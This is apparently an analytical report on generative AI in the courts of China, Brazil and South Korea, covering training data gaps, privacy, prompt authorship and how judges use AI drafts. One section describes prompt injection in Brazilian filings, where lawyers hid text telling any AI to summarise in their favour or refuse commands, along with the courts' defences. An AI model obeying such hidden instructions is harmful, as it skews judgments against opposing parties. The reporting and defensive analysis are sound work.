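If every document counted equally in training, 3,700 cases would have almost no effect on the model. A developer can increase their influence by repeating them many times in training or ranking them first in every search. Neither Sprick nor Xinhua reports how Faxin's developers weighted the four sources, so a judge can infer very little from the 320 million figure about whose view of the law the model has learned.

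### What is missing from the Chinese archive

From 2014, China's Supreme People's Court required courts across the country to upload their decisions to China Judgments Online. The archive grew rapidly until 2020, when courts began to publish far fewer decisions. Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* gives annual counts by He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, that differ somewhat from the court's own, as reported by the South China Morning Post and the newsletter Pekingnology.

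| Year | Judgments published, court's count | Judgments published, He's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million | 19 to 23 million a year in 2018–2020 |
| 2021 | 14.9 million | 16.68 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million | 8.93 million |
| 2023 | 5.1 million | |

Publication has since picked up. According to an official account in the state newspaper Global Times, newly published judgments from substantive hearings rose by 99.8% in a year. The archive held about 160 million documents in early January 2026. *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, by Wu and Yang, puts the total at more than 166 million by July. That suggests roughly 12 million documents a year, more than in 2022 but well short of 2020. The estimate is rough because both totals are rounded and the site also removes cases.

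Wu and Yang estimate what share of all cases the published judgments represent, using a method that Allied statisticians developed in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. Each division of a Chinese court numbers its cases in order every year. If the highest number among *k* published judgments is *m*, the best estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. With 99 published judgments and a highest number of 990, the estimate is 999 cases, so the division has published judgments for about 10% of its cases. Wu and Yang checked the method against 110 known totals and found median errors of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones.

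From 2013 to 2018, Chinese courts published an estimated 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases (mostly suits against government bodies) and 40% of civil cases. Courts in Xinjiang and Tibet often published much less than those on the coast. The South China Morning Post reports a rough calculation that courts published 75.87% of criminal judgments in 2018 and 8.32% in 2022. Of more than 670,000 administrative judgments in 2022, He found only 854 online, or about one in 800.

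The published judgments are not a random sample, so such low rates can distort the odds. The top court has said it wants courts to publish all rulings that could warn or educate the public, which favours certain kinds of case. The court attributes the overall decline to the site's poor usability, the private information in judgments and the security risk of outsiders copying them in bulk.

Judgments can also disappear after they are published, as more than 600,000 criminal judgments did from the site between 2020 and 2021. In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) studied 42 million published cases and concluded that the deletions probably had several overlapping and often improvised causes. They also found that courts try to curate a narrative that protects them from criticism. Improvised deletion is in some ways harder to correct for in training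 data than systematic censorship, because it follows no rule. Serial numbers do not solve this, because they show how many judgments are missing from a court but not who won them, and the odds formula requires both.

The archive is also old because publication has fallen. By the court's count, it published about 30 million judgments from 2021 to 2023, and the archive held 143 million in December 2023. So about 113 million judgments, or two-thirds of today's total, are from before 2021. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced the separate statutes on contract, property and tort. A model trained on this archive has therefore learned from far more rent judgments under the repealed contract law than under the current law. The Thai tests showed that an out-of-date statute can do a lot of damage even when the model is given the text.

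Judges may not face the same gaps. In late 2023 the court announced a second new database, a national collection of judgments that only court staff can use. Many observers feared it would replace China Judgments Online, but it has not. If the court adds the internal collection to Faxin, the model will become more representative, but outsiders will be less able to check it. It is also unclear whether the developers copied the public archive before or after the deletions, so Faxin may have learned from cases that people outside the courts can no longer read.

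Even the tank method, which relies on case numbers, nearly stopped working. Local courts had begun replacing judges' names and case numbers with "XXX" until China's top court told them to stop in January 2026, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). Without case numbers, outsiders could still have compared the archive with national caseload totals, but it would have been much harder to estimate how many rulings each court had left out.

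### Training data that must fit "socialist core values"

Besides choosing sources, the Chinese authorities regulate what training data may contain. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on judicial AI require developers and users to follow "socialist core values" from development through to use. These are the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI require the output of such systems to follow the same values, and prohibit content that might endanger national security or undermine social stability.

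Those phrases are too vague for an engineer to apply, so TC260, a national standards committee, translated them into a technical standard in 2024. According to Sprick's summary of the standard, developers should check training data and output for five kinds of risk: breaches of socialist core values, such as harming the country's unity or stability; discrimination; breaches of commercial rules; violations of rights such as privacy; and failure to meet the safety needs of specialised fields such as health care. A European court would want protection against most of these, and CEPEJ also tells courts to test regularly for discrimination. The socialist core values category would look out of place in Europe because it could cover a truthful judgment that embarrasses the state.

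Faxin's publisher applies the review process it already uses for legal books. Its marketing material promises a "correct political orientation", and the Tsinghua scientist Liu Zhiyuan, who is also at the company that built the model, has said that a legal model needs values consistent with the official ones. Similar expectations appear in the Chinese test LawBench, which includes a judicial examination question that asks which of four phrases is not part of the socialist rule of law. The correct answer is "openness and fairness", which Sprick takes as a sign of political alignment. The question is weaker evidence than it looks, because the official list includes "fairness and justice", so it partly tests whether candidates remember the exact wording. But the list does omit openness and include "serving the bigger picture".

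The requirement probably makes no difference to an ordinary rent dispute, but it could matter a great deal if the landlord were a city government clearing a district for redevelopment, or if the tenants had organised a protest. Sprick argues that Faxin is a tool for extending political control through the legal system. The rules, the publisher's promises and the control of the data all support this argument, but there is no published evidence of what Faxin writes in such cases. The 854 administrative judgments are more concrete evidence of a problem. If the developers relied on the public archive, the model was trained on hardly any recent cases in which someone sued the state, whatever values it has absorbed.

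### Brazil's Codex

Brazil began by collecting everything. Its National Council of Justice worked with the state court of Rondônia to build Codex, a national store of court data that gathers documents from the country's many case management systems. Ferrari and colleagues report that it covers more than 337 million proceedings, with full texts as well as details such as dates and procedural steps. The council uses it for analysis, designing regulation and training models.

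Codex collects judgments from the case management system instead of a public website, so they get in without anyone deciding whether they deserve publication. In the rent example, Codex would contain all 1,000 judgments, and landlords would win 40% of them. It can also hold the parties' filings, which most archives of judgments leave out.

Even a complete court record gives more weight to parties who go to court often. A bank with 50,000 debt claims supplies 50,000 statements of its argument, while each debtor supplies at most one. Judges with heavy caseloads also write near-identical judgments repeatedly. If one judge signs the same template 3,000 times, it counts 3,000 times in training unless the developer removes the copies. Removing them is also a choice, and it would give the most common disputes less weight.

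A system also may not learn from all the texts a court has. VICTOR, an older system at Brazil's Supreme Court that sorts appeals and does not generate text, learned only 28 established legal themes, because only those had enough earlier decisions. It was not trained to recognize rare kinds of claims, however many ordinary claims the court had stored. It returned "inconclusive" when it was unsure, and a civil servant always made the final decision.

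Brazilian developers also decide which judgments should carry the most weight. The labour courts trained ChatJT on case law from the first instance up to the Superior Labour Court, and designed it to help judges write rulings in line with prevailing precedent. A model built for that purpose should not simply follow the majority of first-instance judgments, even if they outnumber the top court's rulings by thousands to one. Ferrari and colleagues call Codex the backbone of Brazil's judicial AI, but they do not say which of the generative assistants learned from it, so it is hard to know how much judges benefit from Codex's completeness.

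### South Korea's seven million records

The dispute in South Korea arose because a nearly complete store of case files also records many of the worst moments in people's lives. The plan for the courts' AI platform includes processing 7,243,781 litigation records, about one for every seven people in the country, so that AI can search them and learn from them. 최 reports that the records include judgments, complaints and written arguments. Under the plan, contractors will also process more than 400 hours of courtroom recordings and transcripts, and build a function that extracts particular people's addresses and contact details from the files.

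Kim Dong-a, the member of parliament who obtained the project's accounts, objects that the National Court Administration did not carry out a separate privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people's data done before work begins. According to Kim's office, the administration's reason was that a 2022 assessment of the courts' new electronic litigation system had found no problem. Kim's office responds that the courts' own data protection rules require an assessment of any part of a system that changes.

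The public knows the administration's argument only through its critic, so it may be stronger than it sounds. The administration could argue that the records stay in a system it has already assessed, and that the AI is one more way of searching them. That would be reasonable for a search function inside the courts' network, but it is much less convincing for training. The 2022 assessment came three years before the courts signed the contract, so it could hardly have considered these four companies, this use of the records, or the risk that a tuned model repeats a passage from a sealed file. The address extractor alone seems to deserve its own study, since users could find an address in seconds instead of searching through the papers.

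The security record makes this more urgent. Park Jie-won, a member of the same parliamentary committee, points out that a North Korean hack leaked a large amount of the Supreme Court's data. According to Financial News, the court dealt with 239,145 attempted cyberattacks in the first eight months of 2026, about 1.7 times as many as in all of 2025. It finished a plan for a new security system in December 2025 but has set no date for building it. The AI platform's more advanced functions, such as analysing the issues in a case, are due in 2027 and 2028, so the courts could still complete an assessment before those functions start, though perhaps not before the contractors have handled the records.

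### What a company may keep

Kim's other complaint, about the unpublished rules for destroying the data, touches a harder problem than it may seem. By the end of a project a case file exists in several forms. If the rent file from the invented example had gone through such a project, the company could be holding all of these:

| What the company holds | What it contains from the rent case | How the court gets rid of it |
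|---|---|---|
| Original file | The claim, the tenant's letters, the judgment | The company deletes it, including backups |
| Labelled copy | The same text, tagged with issues, sums and addresses | The company deletes it or hands it over with the labels |
| Search index | Numerical codes that let software find similar passages | The company deletes it separately from the file |
| Tuned model | Small changes to the model's internal numbers | The company hands over or destroys the whole model |
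| Usage log | The judge's prompts and the unedited draft | The contract needs its own clause for it |

Developers have no dependable way to remove one file's influence from a tuned model, so a company could fulfill a promise to "delete the data" by deleting it everywhere else and still keep the model. If the court wants to prevent this, the contract has to name the tuned model.

CEPEJ recommends that contracts ban unauthorised retraining, which would stop a supplier of office software from using what judges type to improve its product. The ban gives less protection when a court hires a company to tune a model, because the court has then authorised the training. The main concern is then where else the company may use the tuned model. KT, which leads the Korean consortium, wants to sell AI based on the same model family to other customers, and its partner LBox sells AI tools to lawyers. No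 published report shows whether the contract allows either company to use a model tuned on court records in those products. If it did, a law firm could buy a tool that had learned from its opponents' confidential arguments.

A court should also decide who may authorise reuse. If a ministry signs the contract, it could agree to reuse in exchange for a lower price, without asking any judge or any of the people in the files. No contract can prevent all reuse, because the company's engineers will remember how they labelled seven million records and what worked.

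### Controlling the servers and controlling the contents

CEPEJ treats control of infrastructure as the main protection against these risks, whether public bodies run an open model themselves or share the work with a supplier. Either way, it recommends replacing names and other identifying details locally before any text reaches the AI system. Its guidelines are inconsistent about which public body should be in charge, and their opening summary names a third option, the authority that provides the judiciary's information technology, which in some countries is the justice ministry.

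Public control in this sense determines who can read the files and switch the system off, but it does not address the 400 missing tenants. China would pass most of CEPEJ's infrastructure tests, since the top court's publishing house manages the model and public bodies hold the data. Yet the public record behind the model is missing most of the recent criminal judgments.

CEPEJ also advises builders to document and justify the information sources and criteria that a model uses, which would have to include how they weighted the sources. It recommends that systems rely only on certified official legal sources. This would keep invented cases out, but it gives more power to whoever certifies the sources, and a top court's collection of edited cases is clearly official. CEPEJ's advice to balance the data also needs care. A developer who balanced the rent database at 200 wins for each side would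 show judges that tenants win half their cases, which is closer to the truth than 33% but still wrong.

### Law reports were always selective

Many lawyers would not be troubled by this. Editors of law reports, the published volumes of judgments that lawyers cite, have always picked the few decisions that change or clarify the law and left out the many that merely apply it. In a system of precedent, one top-court ruling on rent reductions outweighs 500 local judgments, so it hardly matters if a database gets the proportions wrong. The Chinese court's complaint about usability also has some merit, because a judge looking for the rule on broken heating does not want to search through 166 million documents.

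The reply is right about questions of what the rule is, and for those a well-chosen set of leading cases probably serves a judge better than Codex would. But much of a judge's work starts after the rule is settled. If the law lets a tenant pay less for a cold flat, the judge still has to decide how much less, and for that the judge needs to know what other judges usually do. Leaving out two-thirds of the tenants who won would make reductions look rarer than they are. If editors also preferred unusual cases, the reductions could look larger or smaller than they usually are.

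The comparison also assumes that readers know they are looking at a selection, as anyone who opens a volume of law reports does. A sentence in a draft such as "courts generally reject such claims" doesn't tell readers that someone chose the judgments behind it, and a tuned model cannot list the judgments missing from its training data. Law reports also had more than one editor, so lawyers could look in a rival series or bring an unreported judgment to the hearing. They still can if they can find one, but in China only 854 administrative judgments from 2022 were available online.

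A court can keep a curated set of leading cases and search the full archive as well, as long as the assistant shows which of the two each result came from. Without publishing any more judgments, the court could also report, for each common type of dispute, how many cases each side won and how many of those wins are in the database. In the rent example, one side won 400 cases, all of them in the database, and the other won 600, of which 200 are in the database.

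## Who writes the instructions the model follows

Someone other than the judge often writes the instructions for what the model does with the judgments it finds. The operator writes the system prompt, a top court may issue a template for judgments, and a colleague may share an assistant (a saved set of instructions that other staff can run on their own cases). Any of these can determine which issues a draft raises, their order and the draft's tone before the judge types anything.

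### Two instructions for the same rent file

In the invented tenancy case, suppose the rent is 1,000 a month, so the landlord claims 8,000 for eight months. The tenant says the heating was off for three of them. The file contains her two letters about the boiler and the landlord's invoice for a repair in the spring, but no engineer's report. One ministry might write this system prompt:

> State the rent due and the amount paid. Then state whether the tenant has proved a reason to pay less. Follow the top court's settled line on rent reductions. Write firmly and briefly, and end with a proposed order.

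Another might write this one:

> For each month claimed, state the condition of the flat and the evidence for it. Then state whether the landlord supplied what the lease required. Note any missing evidence. Write neutrally, and do not propose an outcome.

Under the first prompt, the model would probably write that the tenant owes 8,000, that she alleges a heating failure without expert evidence, and that she should pay in full. Under the second, it would probably write that nobody disputes 5,000, that two letters report a cold flat in the other three months, and that the landlord has not shown any repair before spring. Neither draft contains a false statement, but the first counts the missing engineer's report against the tenant and the second counts it against the landlord. A judge who thinks an unheated flat is worth 40% less would award 6,800, but the first draft gives her little reason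 to consider that reduction.

National law decides who has to prove the condition of the flat, so one of these prompts probably gets the law wrong. If a judge makes that mistake, it affects one case and the loser can appeal, but a prompt repeats it in every rent case, and the appeal judges may be using the same assistant. A model told to write firmly will also tend to drop the phrases that show the judge where the evidence is weak.

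A system prompt can be compared to the forms and model judgments that courts used long before AI. The main difference is that a judge or clerk must decide what goes into each blank on a paper form, while an AI assistant fills in the blanks itself. The judge who receives the finished text may not know which parts of its structure came from the prompt.

### A drafting prompt that anyone can read

Brazil's federal appeals court for Minas Gerais (TRF6) has published a complete prompt online. *Assistente Virtual para Elaboração de Relatório de Apelação* (2025) gives a model instructions for writing the report of an appeal, the part of a judgment that recounts the case before the court decides it. The court shares the prompt as a drafting aid, and it may not be the system prompt of any assistant in service, but it shows how much a prompt can control.

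The prompt tells the model to act as an appeals judge with 30 years' experience. The report must cover, in order, the decision under appeal, the appellant's arguments, the other side's reply and the public prosecutor's opinion. The model must include every request the parties make, use only the attached documents and follow this structure whatever the user asks. It must begin by warning the user to read the whole file and check the result.

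A careful law clerk would do most of this anyway, but some of the style rules could cause problems. The model must write continuous prose without numbering the arguments, which makes a missing argument harder to notice. It must also vary the verbs that introduce each party's claims, using a list that includes the Portuguese for "alleges" and "informs". It could easily write that the bank informs the court of a debt and the customer alleges a payment, which would make the bank sound more credible. At the end, the model fills in a checklist on whether its report covers the main arguments. This is a weak check because a model that overlooked an argument will probably overlook it again.

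### Who writes them in practice

China's Supreme People's Court has the most influence over the AI system used by Shenzhen's courts. According to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, the system follows templates and draws on a database from that court, and it generates the reasoning of judgments. Judges had already used it in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases.

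The system also affects what happens before the judgment. During hearings it analyses both sides' statements and flags ambiguities according to predefined standards. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, described a loan case in which it pointed out inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates, and she then asked the parties about them. This was useful, but it also means that whoever wrote the standards influences which questions a judge asks, and so which evidence the court hears. The president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court insists that the judge makes the ruling and is responsible for it. The people who wrote the template do not share that responsibility, although their choices affect far more cases than any one judge's do.

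Brazil's labour courts let many more people write the instructions. Of the nearly 17,000 assistants on ChatJT, users had shared over 429 with colleagues by November 2025, about one in forty. Ferrari calls judges and staff "co-creators" of the tool. The three most-used assistants search case law, summarise cases and write headnotes, but Ferrari does not say who wrote them. Central control is weaker than in Shenzhen. Review is weaker too, because most of the assistants have never been shared with colleagues who might spot a mistake.

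An office can also write its own habits into an assistant. The labour appeals court in São Paulo, TRT2, offers a workshop in which staff learn to build assistants that reflect their office's tone and legal approach. This protects a judge's independence from other judges better than a national template does. But a lawyer trying to change the judge's mind on a point now has to overcome drafts that start from her old view.

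Other Brazilian courts review prompts before sharing them with users. The state court of Ceará (TJCE) runs a prompt library called PromptHub, described in TJCE's *Manual do Usuário* (2025). Anyone with a login can write a prompt, but colleagues see it only after two reviewers approve it. A technical reviewer checks clarity, structure and spelling, and a second reviewer checks legal soundness, compliance with internal policies and "alignment with business objectives". Reviewers cannot approve their own prompts, each approved edit gets a new version number, and administrators can withdraw a prompt from the search results.

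These rules are sensible, but the criteria do not require anyone to run the prompt on real cases or check whether it favours one kind of party. The first of the two rent prompts above would probably pass both reviews because it is clear and short and follows the top court. Authors cannot see who used their prompts, for privacy reasons according to the manual, but administrators can see who the most active users are.

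ApoIA, a tool from the federal appeals court in Rio de Janeiro, goes further on testing. According to *ApoIA* (2025), a presentation on the National Council of Justice (CNJ) website, users can build sets of automatic tests to compare prompts and models, with an AI scoring them. Its headnotes follow the council's guidelines, and the departments responsible for headnotes approved the results.

The same presentation includes an example of an instruction that sets the agenda. ApoIA's case summary lists the parties' requests and assesses whether there is "predatory litigation", the Brazilian term for the abusive filing of claims in bulk. The tool therefore raises the issue even if the defendant has not. A court with thousands of copied claims against the same bank may have good reason to want that, but it also casts doubt from the start on a claimant who has a genuine grievance and a lawyer who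 files many similar cases.

More courts are moving toward shared ways of using AI. The federal appeals court TRF5 has set up a working group whose work includes a bank of institutional prompts. In August 2026 the technology committee of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) suggested making it official practice for judges' offices to work together on ways of using Logos, the court's assistant (STJ, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética*, 2026). Sharing saves work and catches errors. It also makes drafts from different offices more alike, though no judge has ruled that they should be.

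### Should courts publish their prompts?

No court seems to publish the full system prompt of an assistant its judges use. Brazil comes closest, with the TRF6 text and with ApoIA, whose code is open source, so anyone may read and reuse it. But the code might not include the prompts users save in a library. Only judges and court staff can log in to ApoIA, as TRF2's *Entrando na Apoia* explains. A bank with its own programmers could still install its own copy and test its filings on it, but a tenant without a lawyer could not.

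That inequality is one argument for publishing the instructions. Parties who litigate constantly will learn how a court's assistant behaves anyway, from experience or from former staff, and publication would give everyone else the same knowledge. A second argument is that an instruction applied to every rent case works much like a rule of procedure, which courts publish. Publication would also let outsiders find mistakes, such as a prompt that puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Any tenancy lawyer could spot that, while a judge who sees only the drafts might take months to notice.

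The main argument against publishing prompts is security. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), guidance on hidden instructions that the council approved in June, lists institutional prompts with passwords and confidential data among the things a filter should stop an assistant from revealing. Someone who knows the exact wording of a prompt can write a filing to counteract it. Lawyers could also openly write for the summary rather than the judge. Suppliers may regard their prompts as trade secrets, and a judge's own prompts resemble private notes, which no court makes judges publish.

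The security argument for keeping prompts secret is weaker than it looks. The council itself wants defence to begin with how software extracts and sorts the text of a filing, which does not require a secret prompt. The hidden instructions that Brazilian courts found in 2026 were mostly crude, and nothing suggests that the people who wrote them had seen a court's prompt. Secrecy would not have stopped them, though it might slow down a better-prepared attacker. Lawyers who openly adapt their filings to a published prompt are less of a problem, because a lawyer who knows that the assistant lists every request will probably just label the requests more clearly.

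There are options between publishing every prompt and keeping them all secret. CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615* (2025), the council's general rules on AI, requires systems to be auditable without obliging courts to give unrestricted access to source code. Moreira Junior, in *Transparência Qualificada e Uso Ético da Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário*, argues that courts should record each use of AI internally and open the record to people with a legitimate interest. A court could treat prompts the same way, but a party would then have to know enough to ask. It seems better to publish any instruction that applies to more than one judge's cases, and to keep secret only the rules for detecting attacks and the prompts that judges write for themselves. The council's note already asks courts to record which version of the prompt produced each answer, so a court would only need to publish the text of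 each version.

### Instructions hidden in the filings

The parties to a case can also write instructions, by putting them in their filings. The software joins the system prompt, the judge's request and the case file into one long input, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from evidence. The council warns that a model may therefore obey a sentence in a filing when it should only analyse it. In 2026, Brazilian courts discovered that lawyers were trying to exploit this.

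On 12 May, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Amazonian state of Pará, issued the first public punishment for hiding instructions to AI, according to an article from the Mato Grosso bar association, OAB-MT. The court fined two lawyers about R$84,200 (roughly US$16,000), a tenth of the value of their client's claim. Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, reports that the hidden text told any AI to contest the claim superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. Contesting a claim is the opposing lawyer's job, not the judge's, so the employer's AI may have been the real target. The lawyers said they wanted to protect their client from AI. The employer defaulted, and the judge upheld part of the claim.

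Other cases followed quickly. In São Paulo, a judge found that a claim against a bank contained a passage asking any AI agent to grant free legal aid, order urgent relief "if any" and summon the defendant. Because "if any" is not specific to one case, the passage may have been pasted into many. The law firm said that it was investigating and that many people work on its filings. In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, a lawyer had hidden text on all 20 pages of an appeal instructing AI to summarise it in the claimant's favour.

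The Supreme Court's first case of hidden text concerned a public servant whose appointment the lower courts had annulled. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that her lawyer had twice hidden the same passage, which contained more than 400 words of argument and a suggested outcome. He admitted it, took personal responsibility and said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not addressed his point. On 25 September, Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him two minimum wages. Much of the passage was ordinary legal argument that he could have printed openly, but hiding it kept the other side from answering it.

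Five days later Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 in a case arising from the attacks on government buildings of 8 January 2023. Pontes (2026) reports in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* that the hidden text instructed the software to refuse all commands. Moraes held that hidden commands meant to influence judges' decisions or deceive AI models are an affront to the dignity of justice, and he referred the lawyer to the bar association and federal prosecutors. The lawyer, who has appealed, denies inserting the text and says a colleague gave him the finished document.

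| Court and date (2026) | Penalty | Who found the text |
|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas, 12 May | R$84,200 | The labour courts' drafting assistant |
| State court, São Paulo, 19 May | Order to explain | The court, using its AI tools |
| State court, Ibirité, 29 May | R$8,100 | The opposing bank's lawyers |
| Supreme Court, 25 September | R$3,242 (two votes) | The court's technology office |
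| Supreme Court, 30 September | R$5,000 | The court's technical staff |

The largest of these fines is 26 times the smallest. The labour court set its fine as a percentage of the claim, while the two justices set theirs in minimum wages. The council's note leaves sanctions to each judge. In Minas Gerais, the courts' advisory centre, CIJMG (2026), recommends that judges deal strictly with deliberate hidden commands and report them to the bar and prosecutors. The bar can be harsher than the courts. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelarmente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the president's office of the Rondônia bar provisionally suspended a lawyer before it had formally received the court's decision. Suspending a lawyer that early is risky when several people work on a filing and only one signs it.

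The number of known cases of hidden commands keeps growing. The television programme Fantástico counted 83 in state courts, the STJ and the Supreme Court, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). In one, a murder case at the STJ, the text asked any AI reading the petition to accept the defence's arguments. On 11 November, ten days after the programme, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported hidden commands in at least 40 filings at the STJ alone. Some of them may also be among the 83.

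### The courts' defences

The council's technical note recommends several layers of protection. Software should treat every filing as untrusted data and separate the text a human reader would see from anything suspicious. It should keep the suspicious part as evidence without passing it to the model. Courts should then record what was found in the case file, so the judge and both parties know about it. The STJ uses some of the computers it bought for AI to check filings for hidden commands, and the Minas Gerais centre advises judges to add defensive wording to their prompts.

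The council also wants answers in fixed formats. A summary, for instance, would contain only fields such as facts, requests, disputed points and uncertainties, preferably each with a reference to the supporting page. This limits how much a hidden instruction from a party can change the answer and makes its effects easier to trace. But the more a court relies on this protection, the more its summaries depend on whoever designs the fields. If the format for rent cases has a field for arrears but none for the condition of the flat, the summary may omit the tenant's letters even though nobody has attacked the system.

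The council admits that none of these layers is enough by itself. A filter can catch a leaked password, or the words "I find for the claimant" in the output of a tool that should only summarise, but it cannot reliably detect a summary that sounds neutral while giving one side's best argument only half a sentence. The council relies on human reviewers to catch such summaries, and warns that their review can become a formality when they have too many cases.

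### How much do courts rely on AI to read?

A hidden instruction has no effect on a judge who reads the page, so each of these lawyers seems to have expected an AI system to read at least part of the case. In Parauapebas, that system may not have been the court's. The lawyers' expectations are weak evidence of what judges do. Zanin said he does not use AI for his analyses, but he still voted for a fine.

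The way courts found the text is better evidence. According to Marques's *Prompt injection*, the text in Parauapebas was found by Galileu, an assistant that helps judges and staff across the labour courts draft rulings, so a drafting assistant had read the original petition. The STJ trained 32 groups of staff from judges' offices on Logos in May and June 2026 alone. The São Paulo claim dates from 2025, but the court found the hidden passage only in May 2026. Only a usage log could show whether an AI tool had read the petition in the meantime without anyone noticing the instruction.

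These cases show that AI reads filings in several Brazilian courts, but not how often judges base decisions on its output. None of the reports describes a ruling that a hidden instruction changed. This is only partly reassuring, because courts can count only the attempts they catch, and a ruling changed by a successful one would look like an ordinary judgment. In Ibirité, the bank's lawyers raised the alarm, but many defendants have no lawyers who would look for hidden instructions.

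A court could measure how hidden text affects a model's summaries. The council wants courts to keep the model version, prompt version, inputs and outputs of any incident, so that technicians can rerun the same request under controlled conditions. The STJ could summarise its 40 or more filings twice, once with the hidden text and once without, and compare the results. It could then check its logs to see which filings staff gave to Logos before anyone found the text, and reopen the resulting drafts.

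## How judges work with AI drafts

A judge can sign an AI draft, rewrite it or discard it. Her choice probably depends a good deal on whether she had decided the case before she saw the draft.

### Deciding first

The main study of how judges work with AI drafts comes from Shenzhen, whose courts have used their own assistant since mid-2024. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe what they call arguably the first systematic use of a language model by a court to generate judicial opinions. They combined a case study of the court with behavioural science research, then ran an experiment with real judges. In the case study, they found that the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning for it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment.

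In the rent dispute, the judge might decide that the tenant owes 6,800 of the 8,000 claimed, because the flat was cold for three months. She would give the model that figure, and it would draft a few pages on the lease, the letters and the missing repair. She would correct those pages and sign them.

Liu and Li argue that this order is typical and will remain stable however much the models improve, because judges, not machines, are accountable for the result. Yoo (2025), in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*, reports that Liu Guixiang, a judge on China's top court, also stressed that final decisions must rest with humans. The order has a practical advantage too, because a judge who knows why she reduced the rent can tell when the model has given a different reason.

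But accountability only gives a judge a reason to care about the outcome. She can still ask for a draft first and check it afterwards, which may seem responsible to someone with hundreds of cases. The Shenzhen assistant also analyses the case during the hearing, so the judge has already seen the model's version of the dispute when she makes her initial decision. A case study of one court can show that judges there work in this order, but not how many judges elsewhere do.

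### Reasons written to order

The main objection to deciding first is that writing is part of deciding. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they find they cannot justify the result they reached. Suppose the judge's first instinct is to award the landlord the full 8,000. If she writes the judgment herself, she has to explain why two letters about a broken boiler carry no weight, and she may change her mind while doing so. A model asked to justify the same award will produce that explanation without difficulty.

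In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu says that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want" and that this might reduce self-reflection. He and Li predict that the three-step order may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. They describe the evidence from their experiment with judges as mixed, so the prediction remains plausible but unproven.

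Writing may help judges less than the objection assumes. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) revisits an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges the same war crimes appeal. For some judges, the defendant regretted the war and worked for reconciliation; for others, he mocked the tribunal. This difference was legally irrelevant, yet the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. All of them wrote a paragraph of reasons and none mentioned sympathy, so writing did not make them notice its influence, or at least did not make them admit it.

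The same experiment provides a stronger argument for letting judges write their own reasons. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse the conviction, but their reasons suggested that they meant to uphold it. The researchers could see the mistake because the vote and the reasons disagreed. If a model had written reasons for the recorded vote, they would have matched it, and the mistaken vote would have been supported by a well-argued judgment. Three is a small number, and the judges had only an hour, but judges with heavy caseloads are also short of time.

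The reasons a model gives also reveal little about how it reached its answer. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began, to decide the case as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should weigh the consequences of their rulings. It wrote about the realities of modern warfare but upheld the conviction, as it had when told to be a strict formalist. When they told it to act as a legal scholar assessing the lower court, the defendant's character did affect its answers, but it never mentioned this in its reasons.

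There is less risk of the model deciding the case if the judge reaches a decision before asking for a draft. But the losing party appeals against the reasons in the judgment, and if the model supplied them, the appeal court will be testing arguments that may have played no part in the judge's decision. As a simple precaution, the judge could ask the model for the best case for the other side before signing. Researchers who examined judges' requests to an AI assistant in Pakistan found that few judges asked it to criticise their reasoning.

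### Shenzhen's 744 cases

Courts adopt these tools mainly to save time. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports an announcement by the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the Guangdong province average. The court plans for the AI system to be introduced in dozens more cities.

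The court's 50% rise is measured from a 2024 figure of 495 cases per judge. Towards the end of 2024, however, Newsgd reported more than 700,000 cases a year for 1,173 judges, or nearly 600 each. Measured from that figure, the rise would be about 24%. The two figures may count different things, such as cases received and cases closed.

An earlier result has a similar problem. From July to September 2024, the first three months with the assistant, Shenzhen's courts concluded 31% more civil and commercial cases than in the same months of 2023, and 48.5% more per judge. Both figures can be correct only if the number of judges counted fell by about 12%, perhaps because some moved to other work. About a third of the rise per judge therefore came from dividing by fewer judges.

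The reported saving in drafting time also explains only part of the increase. The assistant reportedly cut document preparation from an hour to less than five minutes. If a judge works 2,000 hours a year and the assistant saves 55 minutes on every case, the time per case falls from about 4 hours to a little over 3, enough for about 640 cases a year. That leaves about 100 of the extra 249 cases unexplained, unless a typical case needs several documents. Judges may have worked longer, settled more disputes or received easier cases.

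To isolate the assistant's effect, the court would have to compare the change in Shenzhen with the change in similar courts that lacked the assistant. The gap of 261 cases does not show that effect, because Shenzhen's judges may already have been faster than others in the province. None of these figures measures quality either, and a judge could handle many cases per year by signing every draft unread.

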